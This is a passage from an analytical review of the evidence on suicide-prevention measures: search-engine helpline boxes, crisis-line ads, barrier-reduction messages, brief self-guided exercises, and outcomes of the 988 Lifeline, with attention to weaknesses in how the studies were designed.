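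The finding still gives search engines something worth testing, particularly in places where search results are more harmful, because a helpline box has more to counteract there. In Taiwan, 13.8% of displayed pages encouraged suicide or described how to do it, almost as many as the 15.0% that discouraged it.

### Calls, and what a second search means

The study's most important gap is that it could not detect phone calls. The box is mainly meant to get people to call, but someone who called right away would appear in the logs only as having searched. Cheng and Yom-Tov acknowledge this, and also note that people may search on several devices, so the logs can miss a second search made on a phone.

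Even a correct count of second searches would be hard to interpret. People whose searches included "kill myself" seemed to be less likely to search for methods later, with a hazard ratio of 0.52. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have found what they were looking for, or may have harmed themselves. Fewer later searches could therefore be a very bad sign. (The result may also come from how the model handled overlapping terms. The word "kill" had a hazard ratio of 2.43 by itself, and if the model applied both to the same search, the combined ratio would be about 1.27.)

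Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that helpline boxes do no harm, that any benefit to search behaviour is small, and that search engines should keep them. Keeping them is a reasonable default, because they are easy to show and some people presumably call. But the finding of no harm depends on the same comparisons as the finding of little benefit, so it is just as uncertain.

### Ads that offer the same number

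Onie and colleagues studied paid ads on Google, not the helpline box. Their studies are useful here because the ads appeared on the same results pages as the box, and Google's advertising system counted what people did after clicking.

The first study ran in the United States for 16 days in October and November 2019. An advertising specialist chose 28 suicide-related terms, and Google displayed the study's ad when someone searched for one of them or for something with a similar meaning. The ad led to a simple page with a link to the Lifeline. Google displayed the ad 16,505 times, and people clicked it 664 times (4.0%) and made 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 displays (0.61%). The average cost was $13.57 per call. The study counted displays rather than people, so someone who searched five times could be counted five times.

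This is closer than a click to the benefit that matters, but the study didn't record whether the callers were suicidal, whether anyone answered, or how they felt later. It also had no comparison group of searchers who didn't get the ad.

The missing group matters because Google was probably displaying the Lifeline's number in a box above many of these ads. Onie and colleagues didn't know when the box appeared, so they considered both that some people had skipped it and used the ad, and that it wasn't there and the ad gave people a number they would not otherwise have seen. They suggested that the ad might have worked better for some people because it explained that the Lifeline was anonymous and open all day. But some of the 101 callers might have used the box if there had been no ad, so 101 is an upper limit on the number of calls the ad added among the people who clicked.

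Onie and colleagues judged whether their rates were high by comparing them with advertising industry averages, in which 3.2% of displays lead to a click and 3.8% of clicks lead to the action the advertiser wanted. The industry figures come mostly from people doing ordinary searches and deciding whether to buy something, so they can't serve as a control group showing what suicidal people would do without the ad.

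### Who clicked in Australia

The second study ran in Australia from 2 to 21 March 2022. This time the ads led to a website with calming activities, links to support services and stories from people who had been suicidal. The researchers counted a visit as an "engagement" if the visitor clicked a button for help, downloaded a file, clicked to call a service or stayed for more than two minutes. Google displayed the ads 120,881 times, which led to 6,227 clicks and 1,419 engagements.

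The researchers divided the searches into four types. Low-risk searches mentioned distress or problems such as debt, but not suicide. High-risk searches stated suicidal thoughts, such as "I want to die". The other two types were searches for help with suicidal thoughts and searches about a specific means of suicide.

| Type of search | Displays | Clicked the ad | Engaged after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
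| Low-risk | 108,219 | 5.1% | 21.9% |
| High-risk | 3,369 | 3.5% | 31.4% |
| Help-seeking | 9,079 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Specific means | 223 | 1.8% | 0% |

People looking for help clicked the ads most often, and people who stated suicidal thoughts clicked least often, apart from the very small group who searched for a specific means. This is discouraging if the aim is to reach the people in most danger. However, the helpline box was probably more likely to appear on high-risk searches, so some of those searchers may have called a helpline from the box instead. The ads also never mentioned suicide, so someone who had just typed "I want to die" may not have realised that a general offer of support was meant for them.

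Almost 90% of the displays were for low-risk searches, and only 118 clicks came from high-risk ones. So the overall click rate of 5.2% mostly reflects people who searched for topics such as loneliness and debt, many of whom weren't suicidal. The engagement rate also isn't comparable to the 15% of clicks that led to a call in the American study, because the Australian study counted two minutes on a website as success.

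The paper's title calls the research a randomised controlled trial, but the random assignment was only between two versions of the website, and no group was randomly assigned to see no ad. Google was supposed to send half of the visitors to a general version and half to one designed for their age group. Among people who made low-risk searches, 23.9% of visitors to the general version engaged, compared with 20.3% of visitors to the version for their age group.

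Even in this comparison, something other than chance probably affected who saw which version. For low-risk searches, the general version got 2,440 clicks and the age-specific versions got 3,093, a gap that an even random split would almost never produce.

### Adding the word "suicide"

The researchers then tested whether the ads should mention suicide. People with experience of suicidal thoughts had disagreed about this when they helped design the campaign. Some thought the word could put off people who don't see their thoughts as suicidal, and others thought it would make clear who the help was for. For *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (2024), Onie, Armstrong and colleagues wrote three new ads that closely matched the earlier ones but used phrases like "help for suicidal thoughts".

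For low-risk searches, the click rate fell from 5.1% with the old ads to 2.8% with the new ones. It rose from 6.3% to 8.9% for people looking for help and from 3.5% to 4.9% for high-risk searches, though the high-risk increase was just short of statistical significance (P = .052). Engagements as a share of displays did rise significantly for high-risk searches, from 1.1% to 2.1%, but the published rates imply that only about 19 people engaged after making a high-risk search and seeing an explicit ad.

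The researchers didn't assign the wording at random. The old ads ran in March 2022 and the new ones for 11 days in August, so changes in the season, the news or whom Google showed the ads to could explain some of the difference. A general change in how often people click can't easily explain the whole pattern, because it would have moved all three rates in the same direction. The result is a good reason to test explicit wording on high-risk searches, but it doesn't settle what a helpline box should say. Unlike an ad, a box also already displays a crisis line's number, which makes its purpose fairly clear.

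Research in Japan used a stronger design to compare wordings. Takahashi, Tsuchida and colleagues (2020), in *What are the elements of Internet advertisements to promote help-seeking behaviors*, wrote eight ads, and Google displayed one at random when someone searched for a suicide-related term. The ads linked to a page with a button that called a telephone counselling service. Direct headlines, which asked the reader to get in touch, led to button presses about 1.6 times as often as empathic headlines about the reader's pain. *Empathic vs. Informational Messaging in Search Ads for Suicide Prevention*, a later field study in Tokyo, found that informational headlines helped people get to consultation services, while empathic messages encouraged earlier steps. These results suggest that an ad meant to produce a call should ask the reader to call, although sympathy may get someone to read the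 ad.

### Whether anyone has used a real control group

No published study seems to have randomly assigned some searchers to see a helpline box or helpline ad and others to see neither. The journal that published *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023) lists 15 papers that cite it, up to 2026, and none has a title that describes such a trial. One of them compares Indonesian engagement rates with Australian and American ones and with the medical industry's average, but again everyone in the comparison saw ads.

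Studies that followed people further had no control group either. In Japan, Sueki and Ito used search ads to offer counselling by email. According to SPRC's *Online Gatekeeping and Email Consultation*, about 26% of the people who received it reported a better mood, an intention to use mental health services or a step towards getting help. The researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell how much of this came from the counselling. People often look for help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Ito, Sueki and Takahashi later measured suicidal thoughts before and after the same kind of service (*The effects of the online gatekeeping using search-based advertising*, 2021), but everyone in that study received it too.

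In *Using Optimised Google Ads Campaign to Reach those Under the Radar*, Onie and Larsen (2024) reported a pilot in Indonesia. Of the people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, 85% took a step such as calling a hotline, looking for a psychologist or opening a chat to tell a friend. That rate is high, but it covers only people who had already clicked an ad and answered questions about their history, and opening a chat doesn't mean that someone sent a message.

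Researchers planned a randomised trial next. According to its registration, ANZCTR's *Identifying and Reaching Individuals who have not sought Help for Suicide* (2023), they would recruit 800 people and randomly show each of them one of three pop-ups. Two would include buttons for getting help, and the third would make people close the pop-up and look for help on the website. This could show whether easy access to help makes people more likely to use it. But people are randomised only after they click the ad, so the trial can't measure the effect of the ad itself. The registration has no results. In *To Meet Them Where They Are* (2025), Onie still listed finding a way to link these campaigns to population-wide outcomes as future work.

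Google has had several chances to run a stronger test, because it has kept changing the box. In July 2022 it switched to the new 988 number and added a chat option (Merritt, 2022, *Suicide prevention resources on Google Search*). The next year it added pre-written text messages that people could send to ask for help, according to FOX 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*. If Google had first shown each new version to a random half of searchers, it could have compared how many people in each half started a call, chat or text. Merritt reports that searches for "mental health hotline" had doubled since 2020, but gives no figures on how many people used the box.

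## Compare a bare hotline list with messages that do more

Most canned crisis messages only give people a phone number. A barrier reduction message also includes a question about why someone wouldn't use a crisis line, followed by a few sentences that address their reason. For example, someone who worries that the helpline will call the police might read that this rarely happens.

Three studies have tested such messages with people at risk, and their results seem at first to conflict. Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their study on Koko, a peer-support app. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* by Van der Burgt (2024) tested messages on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* by Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that appeared on people's phones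 after they reported some intent to kill themselves.

| | Koko | Dutch helpline | ResourceBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,580 flagged app users | 1,222 website visitors with severe suicidal thoughts | 36 adults with recent suicidal thoughts |
| Comparison group | Saw a resource list only | Answered the same question, then read general advice | None |
| Outcome | Said later that they had tried a resource | Pressed a button leading to the helpline | Said an hour later that they had used a resource |
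| Result | 48.9% with the message, 39.8% without | 33.1% with the message, 35.7% without | Nobody |

### Why people don't contact crisis lines

Most people in a crisis don't contact a crisis line, and many get help elsewhere. According to *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 8.9% of adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year, and 72.6% of them sought help. Of those who did, 53.2% went to a health care provider, 39.8% went to family or friends, and 17.5% contacted 988, which is about 13% of everyone who had a crisis.

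All three studies asked people to choose their reasons from a menu.

| Study | Reasons, most common first |
|---|---|
| Koko, users unlikely to try the list | Just want to chat (53%), don't want police called (43%), thoughts too intense (31%), don't trust professionals (20%), don't have a phone (14%) |
| Dutch helpline, one answer each | Problems not serious enough (27%), 113 can't help (21%), scared to talk about feelings (19%), would rather solve it alone (12%), scared that people will find out (11%), other (10%) |
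| ResourceBot, asked before the study began | They won't help (66%), can handle things alone (35%), no police (23%), too much time or effort (16%), no professionals (16%) |

The answers depend heavily on which options the menu offers. Koko had asked thousands of users why they avoided its referrals, and raters sorted 245 of the replies. One of the most common reasons was that users weren't in danger and could handle things alone. Jaroszewski and colleagues left this reason out of their menu because they couldn't know whether the person was wrong, and contradicting them might have seemed dismissive. The Dutch menu had a similar option, and it came first. But that menu had no option about the police, so we can't tell whether Dutch visitors shared that fear.

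The people who thought their problems weren't serious enough had all scored in the severe range (21 or more out of 50) on a test of suicidal thoughts. The average score in the Dutch trial was about 33. Someone can therefore be at high risk and still assume that a crisis line isn't meant for them.

A short message can correct a false belief more easily than it can change a view formed by a bad experience. In its message about the police, Koko told users that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases, which might reassure someone who thought it happened on every call. But 25 of the 74 people in the ResourceBot study had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. When these people say that a helpline won't help, they are drawing at least partly on experience.

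Fear of the police can also come from experience. In *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis*, Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026) interviewed three clients and seven staff members at a community mental health service about suicide and psychosis. The interviewees described shame, fear of hospital, and memories of being physically restrained there. Some people were also afraid to call because they didn't know what would happen when someone answered.

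Bornheimer and colleagues are adapting a one-hour session for these clients in which a clinician explains 988, discusses what might stop them from using it, and makes a practice call with them. Earlier studies they cite found that participants felt more comfortable calling and reported fewer suicide attempts afterwards. A banner could describe what happens in the first minute of a call, though it can't make a practice call with the reader.

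### Koko: more people said they had tried a resource

Koko's server randomly assigned 39,450 users to one of two groups as they joined, before they posted anything. The classifier later flagged 775 people in the message group and 805 in the comparison group, and all of them saw a list of crisis services for their country and problem.

The comparison group then went back to using the app. The message group first had to say how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". These people went straight to the services, so that nothing would delay them. The others saw the menu of reasons and could tap one to read a short reply.

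Five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the resources. Only 41.3% answered, usually about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the message group and 39.8% of the comparison group said yes (P = .02). This is a relative increase of 23%, or one extra reported use for every 11 people who answered.

When Jaroszewski and colleagues counted all 1,580 people, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, or one extra reported use for every 23 people. The paper gives the ratio of these rates as 1.20, but dividing 20.5 by 16.1 gives about 1.27. The 1.20 may come from another analysis in which the researchers estimated the missing answers. The mismatch doesn't affect the 4.4-point difference.

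The 20.5% and 16.1% figures count everyone who didn't answer as not having used a resource, but some probably had. If 40% of those who didn't answer in the message group had used one, compared with 47% in the comparison group, the overall difference would disappear. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the two groups had similar response rates and looked alike at the start. But with more than half of the answers missing, a fairly small imbalance would be enough to erase the difference.

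The trial also can't show which part of the message worked. Only the message group had to say how likely they were to use the list, and answering may have encouraged some people to try. Neither which reasons people chose nor how many they explored predicted whether they reported using a resource, but the groups were too small to rule out a link.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of the message's effect on reluctant users. In the message group, 69.0% of the "very likely" people and 43.3% of the others reported using a resource. If the comparison group had the same share of willing people, and those people reported using resources at the same rate, about 32% of its reluctant members reported using one. The message would then have raised reported use among reluctant people by about 11 or 12 percentage points. This assumes that being asked the question had no effect on the willing people.

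### How far to trust the Koko reports

There is reason to doubt the reports of use as well as the denials of being in crisis. Among users who had denied being in crisis, 41% reported using a resource, almost as high as the 44% among all respondents. Unless most of the denials were false, the rate should have been much lower. The question used the word "tried", so some may have said yes after only opening a link or reading a page.

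The follow-up also asked which resource people had used, but the data include no named service for about two in five of those who reported using one. When only named services are counted, the rates of use were 28.0% with the message and 21.7% without it. A gap of this size would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is weaker on this stricter measure. Most people who named a service had used a text line, and only about 5% of all respondents reported using a suicide hotline.

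If both groups exaggerated their use of the resources equally, that wouldn't create a difference between them. But the message group had just discussed using the resources with the same chatbot that later asked whether they had, which may have made some of them more inclined to say yes.

Coppersmith and colleagues cite a similar trial in which a brief automated message also increased reported use of crisis resources. That makes Koko's result less likely to be a fluke, but both trials rely on what people report.

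### The Dutch helpline: more willing, but no more clicks

The Dutch trial recorded what people did on the page. About 3,800 people a month take 113's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

In late 2022, Van der Burgt recruited people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone had to say what might stop them talking to a counsellor. Half, chosen at random, then read a message tailored to their answer, with a quote from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. The other half read the general advice the self-test normally gives. At the end, both groups had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline".

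Among the 772 people who finished, 122 of 369 in the message group (33.1%) pressed the helpline button, compared with 144 of 403 in the comparison group (35.7%). The true effect could plausibly range from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 4. The trial was large enough to make a 9-point increase like Koko's unlikely, at least for immediate clicks among people who finished.

Those percentages leave out the 450 people who quit. About 40% of the message group didn't finish, compared with 34% of the comparison group. This gap could be due to chance, but the longer text may also have led some people to quit. If none of those who quit had pressed the button, the rates among everyone randomised would be 20.0% and 23.5%. Van der Burgt's intention-to-treat analysis, which estimated the missing answers instead, also found no significant difference.

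The message did change what people said they would do. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average stated likelihood of contacting the helpline rose from 2.41 to 2.78 in the message group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the comparison group. More of the message group may have called later, but the researchers couldn't find out because the helpline is anonymous. However, everyone had a button to the helpline in front of them, and the people who said they were more willing didn't press it more often.

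The 35.7% in the comparison group may be more useful to an operator than the difference between the groups, since fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial used volunteers and counted a different action. Still, the trial excluded the people most likely to make contact, which should have lowered its rate. Asking people what was stopping them, or making them choose between leaving and getting help, may have mattered more than tailoring the text. Nobody has randomised those features here, and a simple choice between two buttons would be easy to test.

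### ResourceBot: no reported use after 221 prompts

Coppersmith and colleagues recruited 74 American adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. ResourceBot appeared, at most once a day, when someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. It asked whether they were having a hard time, offered places to call or text, then asked about barriers and responded to them.

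ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and submitted a response 87% of the time, though a response could consist mostly of skipped questions. People chose to see places to call or text only 100 times, and 81 of those times they wanted to text. When asked how likely they were to use the resources, they said "very likely" 6 times and "not likely" 48 times.

An hour after each response, the app asked whether the person had used a crisis resource. People answered 165 times and never reported using one. They said they didn't think it would help (46%), handled things on their own (42%), found it too much time or effort (20%), or felt better without it (15%). They could give more than one reason.

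Separate daily surveys did record three uses of what participants considered crisis resources. One person had called a crisis line, one had gone to group therapy, and one couldn't remember what they had used. So "none" applies only to the hour after the message, not the whole two weeks.

The low threshold may explain part of the result, since many people with an intent of 2 out of 10 might not feel they need a crisis line. The researchers had lowered the threshold because the tool appeared only twice in a pilot. But people with higher intent responded in much the same way, and very few of them said they were likely to use the resources.

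This study had no comparison group, so it can't show that ResourceBot did worse than a plain list. Participants also always had a list of crisis services in the app, and every survey ended with a reminder about the national crisis line, so they probably already knew the number when ResourceBot appeared.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different outcomes, but the gap between what people say and what they do can't fully explain their different results. ResourceBot also relied on self-reports, and its participants reported using none of the resources. The waiting time may matter too, since people had about 11 hours on average to act in the Koko study and one hour in the ResourceBot study, while the Dutch trial counted only immediate clicks.

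The comparison groups may explain more of the difference between Koko and the Dutch trial. Koko's comparison group didn't have to think about whether they would use the list. Both Dutch groups had to say what was stopping them, and only the reply differed. If the question produces most of the effect, that would explain why Koko found one and the Dutch trial didn't. A trial could check this by randomly assigning people to a list alone, a list with a question, or a list with a question and a tailored reply.

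The people also differed in age and experience. In a separate survey, the average age of Koko's users was 18, and some may never have considered a crisis line. ResourceBot's participants were 35 on average, 46 of the 74 had attempted suicide, and most had been in therapy. A message that corrects misconceptions is less useful to someone who has already used the service and disliked it.

ResourceBot could also appear up to 14 times, whereas the other two messages were tested on a single occasion. Repetition probably hurt ResourceBot's results, but it doesn't fully explain them. Even the first time people responded to ResourceBot, 19 of 35 skipped its opening question, and nobody said they were very likely to use the resources.

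A barrier reduction message may lead some reluctant people to try a crisis service, but the evidence that it increases contact is weak. An operator that wants to add one should keep the number visible and let willing people go straight to it, as Koko did. The operator should also record actual contacts if it can do so without compromising privacy, because stated willingness rose in the Dutch trial but clicks didn't.

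### What none of these studies compared

Everyone in all three studies had access to crisis resources. Koko showed both groups a list, the Dutch trial gave both groups a helpline button, and ResourceBot's participants could open a list whenever they wanted. The studies therefore can't show how a hotline list compares with no resources.

We can't, for example, credit Koko's list with the 16.1% of the comparison group who reported using a resource, because some of them might have contacted a service even if they hadn't seen it. The difference between Koko's two groups could have been the same whether the list prompted all of those contacts or none of them.

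### Exercises that people can do immediately

A platform can also offer a single-session exercise, which is a short self-guided activity completed in one sitting. This avoids two of the losses described in the first section, because the person doesn't have to call and nobody has to answer.

*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) studied three exercises that Koko offered to Tumblr users. When someone searched for a mental health topic, Tumblr showed links to resources such as the national crisis line, and Koko's chatbot sent a direct message. More than 1,300 keywords, including slang and deliberate misspellings, triggered these responses. Tumblr also advertised the first exercise, so many of the people who used it hadn't come through a search.

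| Exercise | Started | Finished | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a meaningful activity | 14,434 | 3,679 (25%) | Hopelessness, 1 to 4: 2.60 to 2.16 |
| Finding alternatives to self-harm | 2,961 | 1,652 (56%) | Self-hate, 1 to 7: 5.69 to 5.07 |
| Seeing a stressful situation differently | 1,498 | 848 (57%) | Hopelessness, 1 to 4: 2.86 to 2.31 |

The exercises took five to eight minutes. Teenagers who finished the self-harm exercise also reported a stronger desire to stop, with the average rising from 2.63 to 2.97 out of 5.

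These scores come only from people who finished, who are likely to be those who found the exercise most useful. If everyone who abandoned the first exercise felt no different, the average fall in hopelessness among all who started would be about 0.11 points instead of 0.44. The study also had no comparison group, so some people might have felt better after a few minutes of doing anything else.

Longer versions of two of the exercises have stronger evidence. Dobias cites a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a 20- to 30-minute version of the activity exercise reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive therapy programme. In another trial, with 565 participants, a 30-minute version of the self-harm exercise reduced self-hatred immediately afterwards. These trials make it more plausible that the short versions help, but shortening an exercise by three-quarters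 could remove part of what made it work.

In the Tumblr data, people were especially likely to quit on pages that asked them to write something. Between 3% and 13% of those who opened such a page quit there. An operator could offer buttons instead, or make the writing optional.

A before-and-after study can't show whether such an exercise works better than a list. A randomised test is stronger for that question, and Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) ran one on a single-session exercise embedded in social media, in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* describes a chat-based session for adolescents with suicidal thoughts, but it divided 51 people among three groups, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

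### Newer trials

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to September 2025 that measured suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or distress in adults. It found three studies of messages sent to people whom an online system or volunteer had identified as at risk, and only the Dutch trial was randomised. In an Israeli study, volunteers replied to suicidal posts, and about 70% of the 116 responses were positive. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out people who ignored the volunteers.

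Another test of the barrier reduction message seems to have stopped early. Harvard researchers planned it for RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* lists the trial as terminated. Syfrah, another site that displays trial registrations, lists an enrolment of 29 people, far too few to settle the disagreement between the Koko and Dutch helpline results.

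Messages may have more effect when people see them before a crisis. In a trial that Omnicuris (2026) describes, veterans watched four short weekly videos about mixed feelings towards getting help, fear of vulnerability and misconceptions about therapy. They became substantially more likely to seek care than veterans on a waiting list. But seeking treatment over a month or two is different from contacting a crisis line immediately, so the result may not apply to a banner.

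*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned French trial that will compare a list of resources with contact from a professional. People aged 18 to 25 with recent suicidal thoughts will write to a Facebook Messenger account. A random half will receive a list of services suited to their level of risk. A nurse or psychologist will write to the other half, assess their risk, discuss what makes getting help difficult, and gradually move them to phone calls and then to local care.

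The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months, which is a much more direct measure of benefit than clicks. The researchers will also record suicide attempts and use of health services. Everyone in the trial has already written to ask for help, so it can't show what would work for people who ignore a banner. By December 2025 the researchers had recruited 375 of the planned 386 participants, and they expect to publish the first results in early 2027.

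## Check that the helpline helps those who reach it

The trials in the last section track people only until they contact a service or say they have. Whether the contact helps depends on the service. Much of the research comes from the United States, where the 988 helpline is a network of more than 200 local centres.

### What happens on a call, text or chat

Someone who calls 988 first picks from a menu, for example to reach a Spanish speaker. The network then sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It routes texts by the phone's area code, and chats by a zip code the person enters in a short survey. If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes for a call, or five for a text or chat, the contact moves to a national backup centre. In September 2025 the average conversation lasted 14 minutes by phone, 30 by chat and 53 by text, according to *Suicide Prevention*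 (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO.

Under Lifeline guidance, counsellors should listen, ask about suicidal thoughts and work out with the person how to stay safe. They may also suggest local services, such as a clinic.

Counsellors don't always follow this guidance. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study in which researchers listened in on 1,431 calls to the Lifeline's predecessor in 2003 and 2004. About half of the callers weren't asked about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% of the calls fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Practice may have improved since then. When other researchers monitored Californian hotlines in 2014, counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres.

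### How people feel at the end

In a 2007 study by Gould and colleagues, 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American hotlines rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain at the start and end of the call. All three fell significantly.

Later surveys were also positive. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

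These callers were probably more satisfied than average. Counsellors invited people to take part at the end of the call, so they missed anyone who had hung up, and they didn't invite callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people they asked, 269 refused. Callers can also judge more reliably whether a conversation helped than whether they would have died without it.

The results for chat and text are less striking. About two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat and filled in a survey said that it had helped, and 45% said that they felt less suicidal by the end. On Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, nearly 90% of all texters who answered a survey found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of the suicidal ones felt less suicidal. So about half of the suicidal people in both surveys did not report feeling less suicidal. (The chat and text surveys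 asked about feelings immediately afterwards, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 88.1%.)

Spahn and colleagues found consistent improvement during calls in studies from the United States, Britain, Belgium, Taiwan and Lebanon. Self-reports are not always positive, though. In a similar survey of users of an online forum run by the Dutch helpline, 35% felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. An operator should therefore be more cautious about sending people to a peer forum than to a trained counsellor.

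### The following weeks

The 2007 study also followed callers for a few weeks. Their hopelessness and pain kept falling, but their intent to die did not fall any further, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again.

Risk can stay high long after a call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports that 16.8% of 1,656 young people who called a Chinese hotline carried out a suicidal act within 12 months. Without a comparison group, the figure can't show whether the hotline helped, but it does show that one call often isn't enough for people at high risk.

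Counsellors therefore try to connect callers to longer-term care, but many callers don't go. In the 2007 study, two to four weeks later, only 35% of suicidal callers with a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment. In a different group of callers, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) found in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* that about 52% of the suicidal callers who got a mental health referral used some mental health service afterwards.

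Most of that difference probably comes from whom the researchers counted. The 2012 figure includes people who already had a therapist or other provider. Among suicidal callers, 77.9% of those already in treatment used a service after the call, compared with 24.1% of those who weren't. Some of that 24.1% would have found care anyway, so the call probably brought fewer than one in four untreated callers into treatment. Many callers who didn't use a service thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it alone. Among suicidal callers who didn't use one, 41.2% cited money or insurance.

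### What the missing control groups leave open

As with the email counselling in Japan, some callers would have felt better with time anyway, and a study without a comparison group counts that improvement as an effect of the call.

Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered to create a control group, so the evidence has stayed weak. Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published up to 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared a call with no call.

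One of these trials still offers some evidence that calls have an effect. Gould and colleagues randomised the order in which Lifeline centres received a course in suicide intervention, and observers then rated 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. If callers improved only because time passed, the training shouldn't have made a difference. But the observers measured only what happened during the call, and the trial compared calls with other calls, so it can't show how much better a call is than no help.

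Comparisons between callers are weaker evidence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that callers who made a safety plan were more likely to say that 988 had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plan may have helped, or callers may have found it easier to make one when the call was already going well.

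### Deaths

In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who gets help and recovers. Its title was the Lifeline's phone number. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) covers the 34 days when the song drew the most attention, around its release and two televised award shows. It compares calls and suicides on those days with a statistical model's predictions.

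The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, or 6.9% more (95% interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, or 5.5% fewer, but the interval is wide, from 36 to 453 fewer.

If the extra calls prevented all of those deaths, they prevented about one death per 40 calls. That would be implausibly high for crisis contacts in general. In September 2025, people contacted 988 at a rate of about 8 million times a year. At one death per 40 contacts, 988 would be preventing 200,000 suicides a year, about four times as many as occur in the United States. The song's story of recovery may have helped many people who never called, or chance may have exaggerated the fall in suicides. A banner with a phone number includes no such story, so the study is weak evidence for banners.

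In a newer study, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena examined the July 2022 change from the old ten-digit number to 988, which came with more than $1.5 billion in funding. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the results. Between the launch and December 2024, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide. That was 4,372 fewer than the 39,901 expected from earlier trends, or 11.0% fewer (95% interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

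| | Rise in answered calls | Suicides at ages 15 to 34, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest rise | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest rise | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |

Deaths fell further below the forecast where calls rose more, as you would expect if the hotline worked. The drop was smaller among people over 65, who use 988 less, and young people in England, which had no new national number, showed no similar drop.

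But deaths were 10.6% below the forecast even in states where calls had hardly grown. A straight line through the table's two rows suggests that deaths would have been about 9% below the forecast with no growth in calls. Most of the national 11% may therefore have another cause, such as a forecast that was too high, unless 988 also helped in ways that call growth doesn't capture. The remaining gap between the states could have other causes too. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who wasn't involved in the study, said that states with more 988 use may also be investing more in other kinds of suicide prevention.

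Suicides at all ages then rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). This makes a simple link between more contacts and fewer deaths harder to defend, though one small rise doesn't refute the study.

### Whether someone answers

GAO's figures for July 2022 to September 2025 show that phone service was much steadier than text or chat.

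| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Average wait in a month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Some of the unanswered contacts came from people who changed their minds before a counsellor was free. Even so, the variation in text service matters for banners, because most people in the Koko and ResourceBot studies who used or asked for a crisis line preferred to text. Someone who texts when the service is slow may have to wait longer than they are willing to. Demand is also still growing, and contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier (KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026)).

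Service also depends on where people live and what language they speak. In September 2025, local centres answered from 57% of calls in one state to 100% in others. The national backup takes many of the rest, but its counsellors know less about services near the caller. It also works only in English, so callers to the Spanish line have no backup. The Spanish line answered 84% of calls and 76% of chats that month. Local centres can bring in interpreters for more than 240 languages, but callers have to get through in English first.

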